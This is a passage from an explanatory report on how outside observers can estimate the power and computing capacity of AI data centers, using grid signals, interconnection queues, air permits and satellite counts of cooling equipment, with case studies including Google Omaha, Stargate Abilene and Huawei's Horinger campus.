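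How far a power swing travels depends partly on its frequency. Large groups of generators naturally swing against one another at roughly 0.1 to 1 Hz, and a load that pulses at the same rate can amplify the motion. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) reports simulations showing that AI data centers could set off such oscillations over wide areas. Distant instruments would register them, but an observer would still have to work out which load caused them.

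Of a data center's electrical signals, a sudden loss of load can be detected from furthest away. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, many data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously. Cheerla and Yogarathnam put the drop at about 3,800 MW, while Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* puts it at roughly 3,000 MW. The frequency jumped across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the grid covering most of the eastern half of the US and Canada. A suitable recorder plugged into an ordinary outlet anywhere in that area could have captured the jump. An analyst can estimate the total lost load from the size of the jump, but not how much of it came from each site.

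Whether a small cluster can be detected depends heavily on its wiring. Parshall added the logged power of 16-chip jobs to real recordings from the Caltech campus and ran a detector on the combined data. Grid power arrives on three wires, called phases. When the chips drew from only one phase, the detector found the pulse in almost every hour, even on a line carrying about 5.5 megavolt-amperes (roughly 5 MW). When the load was spread evenly across all three, as is normal for large equipment, the detector mostly failed to find the pulse beyond the building's main meter.

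The false alarm rate was usually close to the target of one a day, but in a few tests it was 7 to 13 times that. Parshall says an AI wrote the appendix with these results. The detector needs a reading at least every five to eight seconds, so it could not work with the 15-minute readings that utilities keep.

A site without a pulse could still be training a model. Operators may smooth out the pulse even if they aren't trying to hide it, because large swings can damage equipment and some utilities now limit them. Southern Company, which runs utilities in the southeastern US, allows a site no more than 10 MW of variation at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The 66.7 MW swing calculated for 100,000 chips would contain 24.9 MW at its main frequency, well over that limit. To reduce the swings, operators can run extra computation when power use would otherwise drop, or add batteries and filters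 to the racks. The rack power supply in *EasyRider* (2026) turns a sudden 80 percent drop in a rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds on the grid side.

### Illegal mining as a test

Illegal cryptocurrency mining is the closest we have to a large-scale test of whether computing can be hidden. Miners run computers around the clock and have good reason to avoid attention. Many of the cases below come from utility and press reports that Parshall collected.

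Utilities often start looking for cryptocurrency miners by checking customers' meters. In 2018 the utility in Chelan County, Washington, where cheap hydropower attracts miners, looked for homes whose consumption jumped and stayed high. In Russia, inspectors visit an apartment if it uses more than 30 to 40 percent of its building's electricity. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, used smart meters to detect 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025, a count not limited to miners. It reported losing 5.14 billion ringgit to miners alone from 2020 to late 2025.

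A meter doesn't record power that bypasses it, but utilities can compare the power entering a line with the sum of all the meters along it. If the gap is larger than ordinary losses, someone is probably stealing power. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro used this method, called energy balancing, against indoor cannabis farms that were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that some 4,000 farms operated at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. Using about 9,000 measuring devices, BC Hydro cut the annual theft by more than 80 percent.

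This is encouraging for finding small hidden loads, but it worked because the growers were stealing electricity. If a tenant pays for every kilowatt-hour, there is no gap between the electricity the line delivers and the amount the meters record. Home miners stand out because they use far more electricity than a normal household. A company with an industrial connection, an ordinary-looking business and a paid bill would show neither sign.

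Finding an unusual load also does not show what is causing it. In May 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat from it. They found a Bitcoin mine running on stolen electricity. The evidence was consistent with both grow lamps and computers.

Other countries have used more than electricity records to find cryptocurrency mines. Iran's state grid company has offered rewards to people who report them, which suggests that consumption data missed some. Iran said in March 2025 that it had seized 240,000 mining machines, which together would have drawn 360 to 720 MW at a typical 1.5 to 3 kW each.

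China ordered a nationwide crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but some miners carried on. That October, the telecommunications regulator in Jiangsu province put the electricity use of miners there at 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of about 11 MW. Jiangsu was never among the main mining provinces, so this figure is a poor guide to the national total. By May 2022, researchers at the University of Cambridge were describing a resurgence of mining in the country.

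A telecommunications regulator can search for miners because their machines regularly contact the online pools that coordinate the work. The Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 also built monitoring software to support the crackdown. The same approach would be less useful for detecting AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a training run's distinctive traffic stays inside the building, and that an operator could disguise or avoid the modest traffic that leaves it.

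A lot of illegal cryptocurrency mining continues despite determined searches. Electricity suppliers in Russia's Irkutsk region had identified more than 8,000 unregistered miners by August 2025. In May 2026, Russia's Energy Ministry estimated that illegal mining in the North Caucasus was drawing 300 MW. That is as much as a large AI data center uses, though it was probably spread across many small sites.

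### Estimating 403 sites without their meters

Legal data centers are not hidden, but their owners rarely publish how much electricity they use. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, writes that the US has no authoritative public list of hyperscale sites, the largest class of data center. She and her colleagues had to compile one before they could estimate consumption.

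In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) began with 675 sites from a private data provider. They kept the 403 whose floor area they could establish and checked these against satellite images. The provider had power capacity figures for all but six, and the team estimated the rest from floor area, climate and grid region. The results appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026.

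Their calculation of annual consumption was simple:

energy = capacity × 8,760 hours × assumed average load.

The 403 sites have an average capacity of 39.9 MW, so together they could draw about 16.1 GW. At full capacity for a year, they would use 141 TWh. The team could not observe the sites' actual load, so it tried four values for the average, from 48 to 70 percent of capacity. These gave estimates between 68 and 99 TWh for May 2024 to April 2025. The central value of 58 percent gave 82 TWh, or 1.8 percent of US electricity use.

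The estimate depends heavily on that percentage. An earlier version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, assumed 66.3 percent and estimated 94 TWh for the same sites and year. The revision lowered the estimate by the equivalent of 1.4 GW of continuous load without any new meter readings. Carlos Gómez Rodríguez, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña, praised the work to SMC España in *Estiman que unos 400 grandes centros de datos de Estados Unidos representan* (2026), but said a precise estimate was impossible because each site's real consumption is private.

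Some of this uncertainty is tolerable in a national total, because errors at busy and quiet sites partly cancel, but not in estimates for single sites. The method would assign 23 MW to any 40 MW data center, whether it was nearly idle or completely full. Its estimates therefore show how much capacity companies have built but offer almost no evidence of how they use it.

The load drop of July 2026 provides a rough check on Guidi and colleagues' estimate that their 142 sites in Virginia used 21 TWh over the year, an average of 2.4 GW. In that single event, 3 to 3.8 GW of load disappeared in northern Virginia, so at least that much had been running just beforehand. The event came 15 months after the study period ended and in midsummer, when cooling demand is high, and the study's list of sites was incomplete. Any of these could explain the difference, but only the utilities and the owners have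 the readings needed to settle it.

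## What do grid connection requests reveal?

Connection requests show planned data centers, which the estimate for 403 American sites left out because it covered only existing ones. They are among the first records of a project because a developer has to ask for power early, often before clearing the land. But they are a poor guide to what companies will build. In June 2026 the Texas grid operator was tracking requests for about 474 GW, while the large loads it had seen running totaled 5.9 GW in its April report.

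### From application to switching on

In the US, a company that wants to connect a large load normally applies to the local utility. It says how many megawatts it wants, where, and from what date, and it pays a fee or deposit. Engineers add the load to a computer model of the grid to check whether lines would overload, whether the voltage would hold and how the system would recover from a fault. If the grid needs new lines or transformers, the utility and the customer sign an agreement on who pays. After construction, the grid operator gives permission to energize the connection, and the load usually rises in stages as the customer installs its computers.

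Grid connection studies are getting faster. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across the central plains, aims to reach decisions within 90 days under a new procedure, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, used to study projects one at a time. By the time a project's studies were finished, new projects nearby had made the results out of date, as ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* explains. ERCOT now studies large loads together.

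*ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive (Vegas, 2026), gave the timetable for the first group, called Batch Zero. Applications closed in July 2026, and results were to follow in April 2027. Each project would then receive a megawatt allowance for each year from 2028 to 2032. After the results, a project could therefore wait from about nine months to more than five years for the power it wanted.

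In the table, the times for applications, agreements and energizing are rough estimates.

| Step | Typical time | What the public can see | Customer's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and deposit | Weeks | Regional totals, in Texas | Not public |
| Studies | 3 to 9 months under the new procedures | Regional totals, in Texas | Not public |
| Agreement | Weeks to months | Contracts that go to a regulator | Sometimes public |
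| Construction | One year to more than five | Grid upgrades by area and cost; local permits | Often in the permits |
| Energizing | Months, in stages | Totals of approved and running load, in Texas | Not public |

Public grid connection documents identify power plants more fully than the large customers they supply. ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026) lists generators that are due to connect by name, size and date, including a solar farm as small as the 17.7 MW Holzer Solar, but has no such list for data centers. The same document includes a utility's proposal for a $492 million "Medina County Large Load Additions Project", which shows the county and the scale of the works but not the customer. Some project titles also show the industry, such as one for a green ammonia plant in the Nueces area.

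Customers' names tend to become public when a contract or dispute reaches the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. Orrick describes an agreement between Amazon's data center subsidiary and PECO, the utility serving Philadelphia, that FERC approved in November 2025. Howland (2026) found Microsoft and the developer PowerHouse Hillwood named in FERC filings over the terms of service for planned data centers in Wisconsin and Illinois. These filings are useful evidence about particular sites, but they appear late in the process and cover only some customers.

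### The Texas queue

ERCOT's large-load queue held 38 GW in September 2022, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial site that compiles the operator's slides. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 it had more than doubled to the 474 GW that Vegas reported, about 90 percent of it for data centers.

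Most of these projects have barely begun the process. The April 2026 monthly report from ERCOT (2026) sorted what was then a 445.8 GW queue by stage:

| Stage | Requests (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements met, not yet approved to energize | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

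Even the last figure slightly overstates how much power the sites draw at once. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines running load as the sum of each site's highest consumption to date, whenever it occurred, and the sites do not all peak together. The lli-radar website gives 3.9 GW for March, which may be their combined draw at one time.

PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, has no comparable total, and its utilities handle the requests. In November 2025, as federal officials considered whether to require a queue for large loads, PJM (2025) questioned whether the benefits would outweigh the "challenges of creating and administering a load queue". PJM's territory has some of the world's densest clusters of data centers, but outsiders have to piece together plans for the area from individual utilities, contracts and permits.

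### Why queues overstate what companies will build

Texas cannot serve anything close to 474 GW soon. Latitude Media reports that the state added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, a twentieth of that. The requests also far exceed forecast demand. Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. If data centers keep using about half the capacity they request, they would need roughly 150 GW of connections nationwide. Data centers in the Texas queue alone are requesting about 427 GW, although some of those requests run to 2033.

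One reason is that a developer who wants to build a single data center can apply to several utilities and go ahead with whichever offers power first, so the same project can be counted more than once. Another is speculation. Land with a promise of power is worth more than land without one, and a developer can apply before finding a tenant. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out that a project can have land, a publicly announced size and a connection request but still lack financing or a committed customer.

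Withdrawing is also cheap compared with building. A project that ERCOT includes in the batch study as a load still needing an allocation must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical capital cost of a gigawatt of facility capacity at $30 billion, so the security is less than 0.2 percent of that cost. This is a significant sum for a small speculator but a modest one for a large technology company that wants to keep the option to build.

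The queue's history gives a rough idea of how few requests turn into load. If every megawatt running in April 2026 had come from the 38 GW of requests on file in September 2022, 15 percent of that capacity would have been running after about three and a half years, or 24 percent counting sites that had permission but were not yet operating. The true share is probably lower, since some of the running sites must have applied later. Some of the old requests may still succeed, but it would be a mistake to assume that most are merely delayed.

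Utilities can discourage weak applications by making them more expensive. In 2025, AEP Ohio, which serves the fast-growing data center cluster around Columbus, introduced a tariff that makes large new data centers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Requests then fell sharply. Many of the requests that disappeared were presumably duplicates or speculative, but it's impossible to tell how many from the drop alone, because a stricter tariff can also send real projects to a neighboring utility.

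### Texas and federal rules

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to bring some order to its queue of connection requests. One provision makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, with the rules due by December 2026, according to Latitude Media. That should reveal when a company requests power for the same data center in both Dallas and San Antonio, but not when its second request is in another state, such as in Columbus, Ohio.

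ERCOT's first batch study has already excluded many requests. Vegas's preliminary count in late July covered 688 projects. Of these, 315 projects requesting 274 GW had no qualifying study. Another 47, requesting 20 GW, had a study but did not supply a dynamic model, a digital description of how their equipment would respond to grid disturbances. That left 326 projects requesting about 205 GW. Excluded projects can try again later, so they have not necessarily been cancelled.

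On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue and warned that the state could refuse grid access to projects that did not disclose their owners and finances, according to Patel (2026) in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* reports that ERCOT had planned to check applicants' documents later in the study and said it could not finish before its August deadline for classifying projects. The state's utility commission let ERCOT continue processing projects during the audit. ERCOT aimed to deliver the audit report by 10 December, according to Walton (2026) in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, and the first 300 or so projects were to wait until mid-December to move forward. The audit should give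 the state a much better idea of who is behind the requests, but that information may not become public.

Federal rules are further behind. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to speed up large connections. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional operators it regulates to either justify their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones, rather than writing one national rule itself. ERCOT is not among them, because its grid lies almost entirely within Texas. In its order to PJM, FERC said that PJM's tariff did not sufficiently address how large customers apply and how PJM studies them, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

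The operators originally had until August to respond, but FERC extended the deadline to mid-November. Other parties then had 30 days to comment, according to White & Case, so a final decision was unlikely before mid-December. FERC has also left open the possibility of rules for regions without such an operator, including much of the Southeast.

In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested treating a new commercial or industrial customer as a large load if its peak demand at a single site is 50 MW or more, even if the site has several grid connections. A company could still avoid the rules by building three separate 40 MW sites. These would also be too small for ERCOT's queue, which starts at 75 MW (Henry, *Large Load Update*).

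### Growth that never joins the queue

Spare capacity, like small sites, can make a queue understate a buildup. If data centers use only about half the grid capacity their operators have requested, then American sites, which together drew an average of 22 GW in 2024, had room for about another 22 GW. Some of that is a margin for hot afternoons and busy hours, but an operator could still install many more chips without asking the utility for more capacity. A company can also take over a cryptocurrency mine or a closed factory and use its existing grid connection.

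The biggest gap in grid connection requests is behind-the-meter generation, which is power that a customer makes on its own site and that never passes through the utility's meter. A company can install gas turbines and start computing while it waits for a grid connection, as happened at Colossus in Memphis. Epoch AI has found that nearly all such sites eventually connect to the grid, so most companies do file a request, but it may come after the computers are running and may cover only part of their power.

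Senate Bill 6 makes this route more attractive. It lets ERCOT and the utility commission restrict a data center's connection to an existing power plant, because the rest of the grid may need that plant in an emergency. Vegas told senators that the restriction applies only to plants that existed before September 2025, so a developer who builds a new plant alongside a new data center avoids it.

Other rules should reveal more of these sites. FERC's June orders cover large loads with their own generation, and an earlier order required PJM to write clear terms for loads that share a site with a power plant. FERC (2026) extended the deadline for part of that work to 16 November. In SPP, a developer can get faster approval for a generator by matching its output to the forecast hourly demand of a nearby large load. To do this, the developer has to give the grid operator a forecast of how the data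 center will run, which is more than an ordinary connection request contains.

### What air permits disclose

A company that avoids the grid by running gas turbines still needs an air-quality permit for them in the US. The diesel generators that most data centers keep for outages need one too. Many local governments put these documents online. Epoch AI, which uses them to track AI data centers, says a permit normally gives the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Applications often include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of buildings planned, which an analyst cannot learn from a satellite image of bare ground.

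The total capacity of a site's backup generators gives a first estimate of its peak load, because operators have traditionally bought enough to carry the whole load. Suppose a permit lists 50 generators of 3 MW each. If 10 are spares and the other 40 can run everything, the site's peak is 120 MW. But the same permit could belong to a site with a 240 MW peak if those 40 generators cover only half of the load.

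Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak power. A likely reason is that a company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, whereas chatbot users expect an immediate answer. An analyst who assumes that backup capacity matches peak power will therefore tend to underestimate the peak power of the largest sites.

Turbines that supply a site's main power are better evidence of its size, but their total capacity overstates the load if the site has no grid connection, because it then needs spare turbines to keep running during repairs and breakdowns. An observer also has to establish whether the turbines are the main supply, a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready, or backup.

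Permits can also go out of date, because companies change the size and timing of their projects after applying. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI still rates permitting documents among the most reliable sources on future plans, and compares them with satellite images and company statements to check how much has been built.

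### Countries without public filings

Such records are unusually good in the US. China does not publish a queue like ERCOT's, and neither Chinese nor European energy totals identify individual sites. Epoch AI notes that Chinese operators also often put their substations inside buildings, so overhead images show less of the equipment than they would at an American site.

Epoch AI estimates that its database, which consists mostly of American sites, covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Missing permits explain only part of the gap, since many smaller sites go unnoticed everywhere. But without permits, an analyst may not learn of a project until workers start clearing the land.

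A Chinese analyst can read about an American data center in a permit or contract before construction starts, but an American analyst would often have to wait until construction begins to learn of a Chinese one, unless a company or local government announced the project.

### Intent, size and date

A request alone shows only that someone was willing to pay to keep a place in line. To verify requests, ERCOT asks a sample of applicants for much better evidence: purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the site. A developer who has ordered transformers and signed a tenant probably means to build. These documents don't have to specify what the computers will be used for, and the tenant may rent the computers to someone else.

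The requested size is usually larger than what the site will use. In Vegas's July figures, the 150 projects in the most advanced category, base load, averaged about 430 MW, while the 315 without a qualifying study averaged 870 MW. Newer projects may be larger, but it is also easy to ask for a gigawatt before anyone has studied the request. The main exception is a site with its own power plant, which could use far more electricity than it requests from the grid.

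The requested date is best read as the earliest the applicant hopes to start. Henry reports that in October 2025, when ERCOT had just over 200 GW under study, most projects wanted power by the second quarter of 2028. ERCOT will spread the capacity from its first batch study over 2028 to 2032, and lines and substations can take longer than planned. A project with its own turbines doesn't have to wait for those lines and substations.

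## How is power estimated from cooling equipment?

Cooling equipment is a better guide to a site's size than the power its developer requests. A developer can request a gigawatt and install a tenth of it, but the operator needs roughly enough cooling to remove all the heat its computers can produce. Epoch AI has developed a routine method for estimating power from satellite images of this equipment, and expects 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be much larger if analysts mistake one kind of cooler for another, and the images don't show which chips are inside.

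### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. For example, its analysts learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched the area on Google Earth, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it from Amazon's site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft sites in an Ohio business park where they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center.

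Without such a lead, data centers are much harder to find. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, even very large ones may look too generic to find from images alone. Its author has direct experience, having contributed to Epoch AI's database.

Cooling units, backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from other big, flat-roofed buildings. The cooling units are rectangles with fans on top, either on the roof or in rows beside the walls. The generators are plainer rectangles without fans, usually lined up along the building. A warehouse instead has trucks and loading bays around its edges. A chip plant can have all three features, so an analyst needs other evidence to rule one out.

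The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images that show land clearing and new roofs. Their pixels are 10 meters across, wider than a big cooling fan, so analysts buy commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count fans. These images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the provider and the resolution.

### From fans to megawatts

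The analyst first identifies the type of cooler in the picture. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans, 24 on each unit at Stargate Abilene. A cooling tower has far fewer fans, each several meters across. Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using relationships it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For an air-cooled chiller, the inputs include the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit.

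Two formulas convert the result into power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that coolers also remove from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is measured at full capacity and is usually a little higher than the annual average because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. Suppose a site has 50 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, its IT power is 91 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.4, its facility power is 127 MW.

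Epoch AI illustrates the method with an image of one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. According to the caption, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the water flow stated in a permit. That flow, 144,480 gallons a minute, also appears in NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department. The industry's usual conversion assumes that a tower cools its water by 5.6°C, so every 3 gallons a minute carry away 4.4 kW, and the permitted flow carries away 212 MW.

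However, NDEE lists 14 towers in two buildings, with a flow of 5,160 gallons a minute for each of the 28 fans. Seven towers would therefore remove only 106 MW. Either the model was wrong by a factor of two, or the 210.5 MW covers both buildings and was mislabeled in the caption as the figure for one.

A mistake in the caption seems more likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power, which is reasonable for 106 MW of cooling with one tower in reserve but far too low for 210 MW. The backup generators also fit the lower cooling figure. NDEE lists 81 large diesel generators for the two buildings, and at 40 percent efficiency they could produce about 235 MW. The buildings would need about 190 MW if each had 79 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2.

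Even then, the permit confirms only how much water the towers circulate, not how much heat they remove. If the water cooled by 8°C instead of 5.6°C, the same flow would remove about 43 percent more heat.

The site may also grow by more than Epoch AI expects. In July 2026 the state proposed to allow 24 more towers with two cells each, according to *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment public notice named after the permit holder. These towers could remove about 360 MW of heat if they matched the existing ones. Epoch AI projects two more buildings of 79 MW each, which would need about 210 MW of cooling at the current ratio.

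### How accurate are the estimates?

A cooler's capacity depends partly on how the operator runs it. Based on product specifications, Epoch AI says the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, though it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. When it compared the model's predictions with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures.

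The model is probably less accurate than those comparisons suggest. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The factor of 1.4 comes from additional analysis and is a safer guide. By that factor, if the model estimates 100 MW, there is an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from Epoch's own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

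The chip model uses a different formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and networking in the same machine. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 system, these two adjustments bring the power per chip to 1.74 times the chip's own rating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes 50,000 of these chips in the first building. With a rating of 1.2 kW per chip and the 1.74 multiplier, they would require about 104 MW of IT power.

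In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six of the eight buildings had a combined 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This closely matches the chip calculation. The developer, Crusoe, had already reported the same figure per building, so Oracle's statement does not test the cooling count.

Epoch AI now lists 824 MW for the site, which assumes that the last two buildings opened by November. It inferred that date from how long an earlier building took to start operating after reaching the same stage of construction. Such forecasts can be too early, as Epoch AI's own figures for Abilene show. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but it was still below that in early September, since six buildings at 147 MW each come to 882 MW.

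### Mistaken and missing fans

The worst error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Its analysts applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned the equipment was air-cooled. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing sites, writes that over 90 percent of the facility uses dry cooling.

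A fan on a dry cooler removes much less heat than a fan of the same size on a cooling tower, because the tower also evaporates water. Microsoft has said that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across. The mistaken estimate of 1.5 GW comes to 8.7 MW per fan, similar to the 7.5 MW per fan at Omaha if the 210.5 MW there covers both buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or a little over 2 MW per fan if all 172 fans serve that building.

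Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) also gave an estimate that was much too high by Epoch AI's current figures. It put each building at around a gigawatt, with a warning that the figures were more speculative than its others. The current estimate for the first building is about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Lockwood similarly believes the site is a 450 MW project.

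Microsoft is building several identical Fairwater data centers elsewhere in the US, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. An analyst who misestimates the power of one from its cooling equipment could repeat the error at all of them.

Standard Amazon data centers show no obvious cooling fans from above, although one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. A search for rows of fans alone would therefore miss some large AI sites. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so analysts have to rely on permits, company statements and other evidence. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

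Despite these failures, counting coolers can be a useful check on what companies claim. In January 2026, Elon Musk was describing Colossus 2 as a gigawatt site when satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By June, the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW, according to Epoch AI's calculations, while a company filing implied at least 830 MW. The three figures agree closely, though the analysts apparently knew the company's figure when they made the comparison.

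The original Colossus site is a weaker example because the estimated range is so wide. Epoch AI estimated roughly 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as in line with the published 300 MW, but a published figure of 200 or 450 MW would also have fit.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is the country's biggest AI chip developer. Cottier and Bye acquired high-resolution satellite images of the campus's three zones, called West, South and North.

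All three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, but the cooling on their roofs differs. In an image from August 2026, one North zone building had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Two South zone buildings had many more towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to pack in more than ten times as much power as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded from the limited cooling that the North zone probably did not house powerful AI chips. That left two apparently complete buildings in the West and two in the South. The cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 MW.

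They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One was colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans. A satellite of this kind records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a different place in each color and leaves colored fringes. Another was what looked like condensed water vapor above the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the evidence for each building:

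| Building | Judged operational | Main evidence | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | Colored ghosts on fans; vapor in March 2026 | 42 MW |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | Colored ghosts on fans; cars parked in front | 45 MW |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | Colored ghosts on fans | 83 MW |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice that construction was complete | 46 MW |

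The dates for the first three are those of the satellite images, so the buildings may have started earlier. Moving fans are good evidence that a building is operating, but an image doesn't show how fast they turn, so they are poor evidence of how hard it is running. A lack of vapor is weak evidence that a building is idle, since vapor tends to be visible only when the air is cool or damp. In March 2026 analysts saw no vapor above Building 4, but the crane they saw over it was better evidence that it was not fully running.

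The four buildings in the table total 216 MW rather than 286 MW because Epoch AI adjusts for empty racks. It uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the Horinger New Area, the district where the campus is located. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than that. Building 2 has not opened yet, so the total so far is 170 MW.

Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips the site holds, assuming a four-month lag between sale and deployment. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of the 910C chips sold by the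 end of March 2026. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but the sales figures are also estimates.

The top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, so this is a rough estimate of the site's capacity, but it is good enough for the study's comparison. Epoch AI's current figures for Colossus 2 are 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of Horinger's interval is less than a tenth of that computing capacity.

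The gap between China's and America's total computing capacity depends on how many such sites each country has. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs and thought only two other sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* now puts one of them at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50 percent more than Horinger.

### Computing per watt

Colossus 2 has about 7 times the IT power of Horinger but about 18 times the computing capacity, because its chips do more computing per watt. The table shows IT power divided by computing capacity, using Epoch AI's current figures for both.

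| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 kW |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |

An observer who knew that a site had 200 MW of IT power, but not which chips it used, could only estimate its computing capacity as between about 95,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents. Better images of the cooling equipment would not narrow this range.

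*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) calculates that Nvidia's GB200 system does 2.6 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. The figures for Horinger and Abilene differ by the same factor. This is only weak confirmation, because both calculations depend on the chips' specifications.

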